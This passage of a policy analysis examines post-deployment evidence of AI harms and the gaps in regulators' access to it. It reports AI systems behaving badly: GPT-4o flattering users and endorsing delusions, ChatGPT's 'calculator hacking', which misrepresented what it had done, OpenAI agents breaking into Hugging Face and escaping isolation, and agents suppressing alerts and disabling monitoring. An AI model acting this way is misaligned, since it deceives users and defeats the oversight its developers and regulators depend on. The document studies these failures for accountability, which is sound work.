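Mengesha and colleagues examined chatbots and self-harm in the United States, where the evidence ranges from individual tragedies to estimates for the whole population. Several families have sued chatbot companies after a suicide. A family's account is an anecdote, and if investigators confirm it, it shows that a chatbot can respond badly to a person in danger, but not how often this happens.

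The number of entries in an incident database can differ greatly from the number of harms. A search of the OECD's monitor produced eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looked like a steep rise. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two entries that did not describe individual cases. One was about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

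A rate divides the number of cases by exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. To estimate one, Mengesha and colleagues started with OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined it with figures for web traffic and for how well successive models had responded. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million such conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, but the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%. A regulator looking only at the count would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, although each conversation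 had probably become safer.

The estimate is fragile because it extends OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users was falling and Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini. Allowing for such uncertainties, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers don't register their attempts and most failures go unreported, so there is no reliable count of attempts to divide by.

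People already in distress are the ones who start these conversations, so even an exact rate of self-harm among them would not show whether chatbots contributed. Showing cause requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers might compare users of a chatbot whose safeguards had improved with users of a rival that had not changed, but they would have to link private conversations to health records and count the people a chatbot had talked out of harming themselves. Controlled experiments can answer some causal questions more directly, where they are ethical.

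### Do real incidents trigger the monitoring duties?

Under existing laws and official guidance, organisations should monitor their AI systems after release. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that they do so when a system fails. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after release, and removed malicious misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They used software to search the reports for evidence related to nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from NIST. For example, a mention of a recall or suspension counted as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn a faulty system.

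The researchers found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires in 77.1% of the incidents. They also found no sign of a report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to require one under the Act. Organisations suspended, recalled or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but typically after the harm and under outside pressure. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2% of these the public record contained too little information to judge compliance.

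Of the 480 incidents, 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits, and the organisations' own monitoring found only 24. Of those 24, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues call internal monitoring a strong sign of better compliance, though they caution that well-run organisations may simply both monitor their systems and comply. They expect that organisations fix many faults quietly, so the database exaggerates the share found by outsiders.

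The comparison has a more basic flaw. The researchers scored monitoring partly by how the incident came to light, so an organisation that found its own fault received credit for monitoring almost by definition. The 77.1% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a journalist may not mention monitoring that took place, and the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, so in many of these cases no such duty yet existed. Mumtaz and colleagues do not present their results as legal findings. Their evidence does support a narrower conclusion that matters to regulators: the public record of an incident seldom shows whether anyone was monitoring the system. The study excluded deliberate misuse, so it provides no evidence about how well companies detect criminals.

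### Clean records and rare catastrophes

A long period without serious harm is also evidence, and its strength can be estimated with what statisticians call the rule of three. If *n* independent attempts to cause such harm have all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives the upper limit of 3/*n*.

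The upper limit on the risk depends on which conversations are counted in *n*. Suppose a company reports a billion conversations without a disaster, including 100 real attempts at serious harm. Almost all of the billion were about recipes, homework and the like, and could not have led to a disaster, so the relevant *n* is 100. A hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, whereas counting every conversation would put the risk below three in a billion. If 1,000 people made such attempts the following year, as many as 30 might succeed. The limit is higher still if the attempts were not independent, for instance because one group kept repeating the same failed method.

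The success rate also applies only to a particular model with particular safeguards. When the developer releases a stronger model or changes a filter, the old record no longer limits the rate, and the count of attempts starts again from zero. A regulator can carry the old record over only by assuming that the change did not raise the risk, but whether it did is usually what the regulator wants to find out. If 100 people attempt serious harm every six months and the developer releases a new model just as often, the upper limit on the success rate never falls below 3%, however many years pass without an incident.

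For a catastrophe that could kill thousands of people, a regulator might count each year as one trial. If the true risk were 1% a year, a decade without such an event would be about 90% likely. If the risk were 5% a year, a decade without one would still be about 60% likely, so ten quiet years would do little to distinguish the two. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 quiet years, and the models and the criminals would have to stay the same throughout.

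Waiting for the first case would settle the matter sooner, but that case is what the regulator wants to prevent. The time to detect the hazard (*D*) would then be at least as long as the time until the harm is done (*H*), so no government could act quickly enough to meet the timing condition.

Because severe accidents are rare, high-risk industries also study events that happen more often. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Nuclear engineers also work backwards from a possible accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to do the same for AI, in which researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate how much easier AI would make each one. Tests can supply some of these estimates, but where past data are missing, researchers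 may have to rely on expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues find that the limits of this method for frontier AI remain underexplored.

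## What release has revealed that testing missed

Common faults that do little lasting damage leave a much fuller record than catastrophes, and most of the best examples of learning from release involve such faults. These examples support the visibility premise only where testing before release could not have shown the same thing.

### GPT-3 and the customers OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI designed its rules and detection system for GPT-3 around the misuse it expected, such as political disinformation. After release, it encountered medical spam and racist role-play, which they were not designed to address. In March 2022, 21 months after opening access, it acknowledged that it had been slower to deal with misuse for which it had no clear policy.

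Erotic role-play was another surprise. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, recalls in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that in the spring of 2021 he found a text-based game built on the company's models whose stories quickly turned into sexual fantasies, started by either the player or the AI. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses.

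A test before release could have shown that GPT-3 was able to write an advertisement for a fake medicine, but not how many of the first customers would want one. OpenAI also found that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built new ones and trained its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech and harassment. GPT-3 therefore supports the visibility premise well. Regulators gained less from it, since they could read OpenAI's published account but the company was still only "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on incidents.

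### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and expected users to notice only a subtle change. But the new version was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to its training. Developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, they added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable replies. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

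OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users try different versions of a product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt wrong and set up a channel to discuss its flattery. Managers had to choose between the team's impressions and the test figures, and they launched the new version.

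Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended the episode after five days.

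OpenAI concluded that real use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. But the A/B test was also a small release to real users, and it gave misleading results because it measured what people liked. The company learned of the problem from its most vocal users, who complained publicly once everyone had the update.

A pre-release test could also have found the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid. Adler estimates that a check costs less than $10 in computing. It is fairer than usual to say afterwards that the developer should have run a particular test, because OpenAI had already named the problem.

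Going back to the previous version did not end the problem, because that version, released in late March, was sycophantic too. During March, Altman and other company leaders had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

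Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises. In August, after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The same month it changed its default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

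OpenAI took two days to recognise the open flattery, and about five months from the first emails to replace the model. Praise for a soggy cereal cafe is obviously absurd from a single reply. Someone slowly coming to believe a delusion has little reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees, and a test that examines one reply at a time may also miss the problem.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI was unusually frank about a bad decision. It promised to communicate better with users but did not mention informing any authority. Flattery alone would not meet the European or Californian definition of an incident that companies must report.

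### Counting users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used the guides to measure conversations on its service. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and Gizmodo cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion messages a week, so the percentages represent large numbers of people and messages.

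| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

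The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such low figures considerably, and that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 users as possibly psychotic or manic, that would add about 240,000 people a week, more than 40% of the published total. Missed cases would push the true number up. OpenAI gave no margin of error for either kind of mistake. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* points out that the figures had not been peer-reviewed and that automated analysis might affect their validity.

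Adler complained that OpenAI had published no earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether matters had improved, although Altman had announced two weeks earlier that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. OpenAI did report that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations had fallen by 65 to 80%, but it measured that drop from the 15 August version of GPT-5, not from the GPT-4o of the spring. In a separate review of difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the replies, so even experts often differ about what a good answer is. Adler wants companies to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other safety data.

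Hospital records provide a partial check on OpenAI's figures. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of American patient records, estimated that conversations with AI had worsened the illness of 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. The researchers wrote that this "converges with" OpenAI's evidence, but their figure is a share of people already diagnosed, while OpenAI's are shares of all users and all messages, so the similar size of the figures is not confirmation. They acknowledged that their method of finding cases could bias the result. They found many cases after the release of GPT-4o, but their study could not show that the model was responsible.

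OpenAI staff saw the danger five years before anyone counted the users it might affect. In 2020, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they looked closely at Replika, an AI companion app that ran on the company's technology, because its use had boomed during the pandemic. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Testing had therefore revealed the hazard, but only release could show how many people it might affect, and only after the company began to look.

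OpenAI has since turned some of these lessons into tests, adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard checks for new models. In September 2026, it published a wider set of test conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests had focused on emergencies and neglected everyday conversations about stress or relationships.

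Regulators received the October percentages when the public did, at a time the company chose. In June 2026, Mills Rodrigo wrote in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that policymakers still lacked basic knowledge, largely because of the companies' deliberate secrecy. Some evidence may reach officials through the courts instead. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which the company had retired by then (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*).

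### Two findings from 2026

Anthropic found a related problem in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a version of Claude to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or decisions. In 0.076% of conversations, the potential to distort beliefs was severe, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations.

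These grades measure potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They regard this as a minimum because people may never return to tell the chatbot what happened. Their check on the grading was fairly lenient, since Claude counted as agreeing with human reviewers if its rating was within one step of theirs on a four-step scale, so it could rate a moderate case as severe and still pass.

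In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This matches what OpenAI had seen with GPT-4o, so a developer that relies mainly on user satisfaction may draw the wrong conclusions. The proportion of problematic conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Laboratory tests would have revealed part of the problem. When the researchers gave invented prompts to a scoring model trained to favour honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the worse answer higher.

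The second finding concerns a fault that ordinary users would rarely notice. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which researchers at OpenAI call "calculator hacking". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could have caught it earlier. They took real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. Software then searched the replies for faults. This procedure would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

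Replaying also helped predict how often known faults would occur. When a fault's real rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

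The method still makes serious mistakes. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Across the 20 kinds of fault they tracked in that model, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the old rates would continue. They attribute the largest errors mainly to technical differences between the replay and the live service, which engineers may be able to remove.

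A replay needs conversations from an earlier release, so this evidence partly supports iterative deployment, but it also weakens the argument that the public must meet each new fault first. Old conversations cannot show what people will do with a new ability, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on replay results when a model's abilities change abruptly. Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using it, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time. A regulator could do the same without private conversations if the developer gave it access to the new model before release.

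### When release teaches quickly

Release taught developers quickly when four conditions held.

| Condition | Why it helps | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is frequent | Many cases turn up within days | Spam written with GPT-3 | A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations |
| It shows quickly | A single exchange is enough to recognise it | Praise for the soggy cereal cafe | Delusions that grow over weeks |
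| The user or the developer can see it | Somebody can complain or investigate | Calculator hacking, which appears in the company's records | Distress in conversations that nobody searched |
| An update can reverse it | The developer can act on weak evidence at little cost | The withdrawal of the April update | A death, or an attachment that has already formed |

Rare failures are much more likely to appear after release than in any test, because a released service handles far more messages. Williams and colleagues note that a test of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. A fault that occurs once in 10 million messages would appear about 1,800 times a week in a service that handles 18 billion messages a week. The company still has to pick these failures out from the false alarms.

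A release can also become harder to reverse while the company is learning from it. OpenAI took only a day to restore an older model in April, but when it replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5 in August, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. By then, Altman had promised that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The change was still technically easy, but users' attachment had made it harder for the business, which is an early form of entrenchment.

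These cases include only hazards that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often release reveals a hazard. They are also more useful to developers than to regulators. A company can usually fix a fault by itself if the fault is frequent, quick to appear, visible and reversible, and it has a commercial reason to do so when users complain. Regulators are needed most when one of these conditions fails, such as when users like the fault, but release has produced the least evidence about those cases.

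## Developers' control of usage and misuse data

When users like a fault or never notice it, the best remaining evidence is usually in the developer's records. The disclosure premise is that the developer will pass this evidence to the state. Between September and November 2026, the governments of British Columbia and California each sued OpenAI, and both complained that it had kept relevant records from them.

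### What a developer can and cannot see

A company that hosts its own model can see the prompts and replies, the accounts behind them, the requests the model refused and the cases its reviewers flagged. The refusals are especially useful because they usually aren't recorded anywhere else. To estimate an upper bound on the risk of serious misuse, a regulator would need to know how many people had tried. Only the company can count them, and even it has to guess which requests were serious.

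A developer can see little beyond its own service. It has no record of how people use an open-weight model they have downloaded, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Some business customers run private copies, or have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their messages. Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of harm may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and application makers. When the effects are diffuse, a developer may learn of them only if the people affected come forward.

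These blind spots can make a company's figures misleading even when they are accurate. Suppose a company becomes better at catching criminals, and half of them switch to a downloaded model. The company's records will show that misuse has halved, although the total is the same. Even with full access to those records, a regulator would need figures from victims or the police to notice this.

Developers sometimes lose track of their own models too, and they cannot disclose what their monitoring has missed. OpenAI has said that it learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state also notes OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring,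 according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Threat reports

Most of what the public knows about misuse of hosted models comes from threat reports published by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each case, the reports typically describe who the users seem to have been, what they asked for and what the company did about it. These cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

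In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. A network is a group of accounts that seem to work together, so it may be one person or a whole government department. The figure therefore does not count people, accounts or attempts. It also depends on how much the company detects and how much of that it publishes:

published cases = real cases × share detected × share published.

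If OpenAI detected half of all such networks and published half of those, 40 published cases would imply 160 real ones. If it detected 5% and published 10% of those, there would be 8,000. The reports don't rule out either figure.

The company also chooses which cases to publish. It has good reasons to prefer cases that are new, fully investigated and useful to other defenders, so routine misuse, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to correct spelling, is unlikely to appear. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic suggested that its cases probably reflected patterns across all frontier models. This is plausible, since misusers can easily switch services, but a few cases chosen by one company cannot confirm it.

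For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the Google Threat Intelligence Group examined how government-backed hacking groups it was already tracking used Gemini, Google's chatbot. It found users from more than 20 countries. Because Google started from a list of known groups, it came closer to having a total against which to measure misuse. But the method misses newcomers, including anyone who could not have attempted an attack without AI.

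Outsiders can check reports of propaganda campaigns more easily than reports of break-ins, because propaganda campaigns leave public posts that independent researchers can find. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 on a state-sponsored spying campaign, several security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details that would let them look for the same attackers elsewhere. Such details can also show attackers how the company caught them, so a developer may have a legitimate reason to omit these details from a public report. That reason is much weaker for a confidential report to an authority.

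### Clio and the Economic Index

Unlike threat reports, which cover a few bad cases, usage analysis tries to describe how everyone else uses AI. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, Claude notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details. Software groups conversations with similar notes. Claude then summarizes each group and sorts the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, because a very small group might identify somebody.

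In a test on invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, which a reviewer reading one conversation at a time would have missed because no single conversation looked like a violation.

Clio's privacy protections make it harder to find the rare events that regulators need to know about. If a billion conversations include 100 real attempts at serious harm, these attempts will probably be grouped with many harmless conversations about chemistry or programming, or form a group so small that Clio discards it. Clio is much better at showing common uses. It is also limited by Claude, which takes the notes and may accept a criminal's cover story when describing a conversation's topic.

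The Anthropic Economic Index applies the same method to work. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched about 4 million Claude conversations to the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. People worked on the task with Claude in 57% of cases and mostly handed it over in 43%.

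The first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index covered people using the chat application, but not companies that connect their own software to Claude. When Anthropic added those companies in September 2025, they handed the task over to Claude in 77% of cases, compared with about half for people using the application. A labour ministry that relied on the first edition would have underestimated automation, because that edition left out the customers most likely to automate.

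Outside economists can analyze the data Anthropic publishes from the index, but they receive only totals, and Anthropic decides which questions Claude answers about each conversation. A conversation also does not show whether the user was at work, used the answer or replaced a colleague with it. Customers differ between developers, and programmers are unusually common among Claude's. Regulators can use usage data to decide where to look for effects on jobs, but employers and workers have most of the evidence about the effects themselves.

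### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

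If both figures count the same thing, the public had heard of about one incident in three. They may not, because "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid to the Hugging Face break-in. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta's office added to the ambiguity by calling the break-in one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". A private lawsuit filed four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), refers to reports that several developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Without a shared definition, it is impossible to tell whether these numbers conflict.

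Regulators would still want to know how the 27 differed from the rest. OpenAI may have published the serious incidents and left out trivial ones, published those it had finished investigating, or published mainly what outsiders were likely to find. An earlier episode gives some reason to consider the last possibility. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

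OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to report and could change its mind.

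California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for something every major AI company had found.

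The state may lose its case, but the disclosure premise does not depend on the outcome. If the two figures are roughly comparable, voluntary publication covered only a minority of the incidents, and the state learned the larger number only after opening an investigation. That number became public about four months after the break-in. Even then, the state had a total but too little detail to work out what went wrong in each case.

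### A break-in below the reporting threshold

California's law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law aims to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

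However, California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the break-in does not fit easily into any of them.

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
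| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Far smaller known harm |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable: the agents got around their isolation and used unauthorised channels, but somebody would have to establish deception and greater catastrophic risk |

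Only the fourth kind can occur before any harm, and identifying it requires difficult judgements about deception and risk. The developer makes these judgements first, because it has the logs. If it concludes in good faith that nothing deceptive happened, the state receives no report and cannot review the conclusion.

The threshold was partly a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and later signed the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both, told Pho that this was a mistake. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. By autumn 2026, even OpenAI wanted the law to cover serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

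Eighty reports from a company of OpenAI's size are few enough for a handful of officials to read, so they would not justify a high threshold, though one can be sensible when a lower threshold would flood a small office with trivial reports. It would be harder to define a near miss precisely enough that companies report a break-in but not every refused login. SB 53 has one other route for such evidence, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But those assessments would not include incidents the company did not foresee.

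### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent threat. The company closed the account, and the shooter continued on a second one. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI cited the user's privacy and that Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

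British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI gave the chat logs to the federal police after the attack but has refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* and Tom's Hardware. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes connected with their products, but she had to do so without seeing the conversations that prompted her request.

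According to the province, the failure came after detection. OpenAI noticed a warning sign eight months before the harm, so the time to detect (*D*) was short. The information then stayed with people who could close an account but could not visit a home or check whether a teenager had a gun.

The lawsuit's claim about prevention is harder to assess. Nobody knows what the police would have done, and violent talk is not always a crime. Hindsight also draws attention to the one case in which the reviewers' fear came true. If reviewers recommended contacting the police about one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the police would receive about 800 referrals a week, nearly all about people who would never attack anyone. Some people might stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to one that nobody monitors.

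To judge OpenAI's threshold, a regulator would need to know how many referrals its reviewers recommended, how many its leaders rejected and what happened to the people concerned. A regulator can't learn any of this from the shooting, and no AI-specific law required OpenAI to disclose it. A similar attack in California would not have met SB 53's triggers, because the harm would have been too small to count as a catastrophe and nobody had lost control of a model.

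### The duties in force

In November 2026, California and the European Union still had the only AI-specific reporting duties in force for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 |
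| California, SB 53 | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries of assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Nothing; the summaries are confidential |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An annual report by a new state office |
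| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Little, since officials must protect confidential information |

The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it has postponed its main rules for these systems until at least December 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). As first passed, New York's law covered critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and certain events that showed an increased risk of it, such as a model acting without a user's request. New York's legislators then replaced this with California's definition, which has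 the gap that Hugging Face exposed.

The European code might have covered the break-in, because its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has never released. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $300 million.

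Under each of these duties, the developer decides whether an event qualifies. Binding requests for information let the regulator choose what to ask. The European Commission issued its first such requests in August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer for refusing to answer or for giving incomplete or misleading information. Officials cannot request the file on an incident they have never heard of, but they can ask for a list of every incident of a given kind, which is roughly what California sought from OpenAI.

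Regulators can also get evidence from employees. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who disclose catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and lets those staff sue if they do, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a reviewer worried about one violent user would probably not qualify. Members of the public can also send confidential reports through the state's portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains, but they rarely have the developer's logs.

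### Why developers withhold, and the replies

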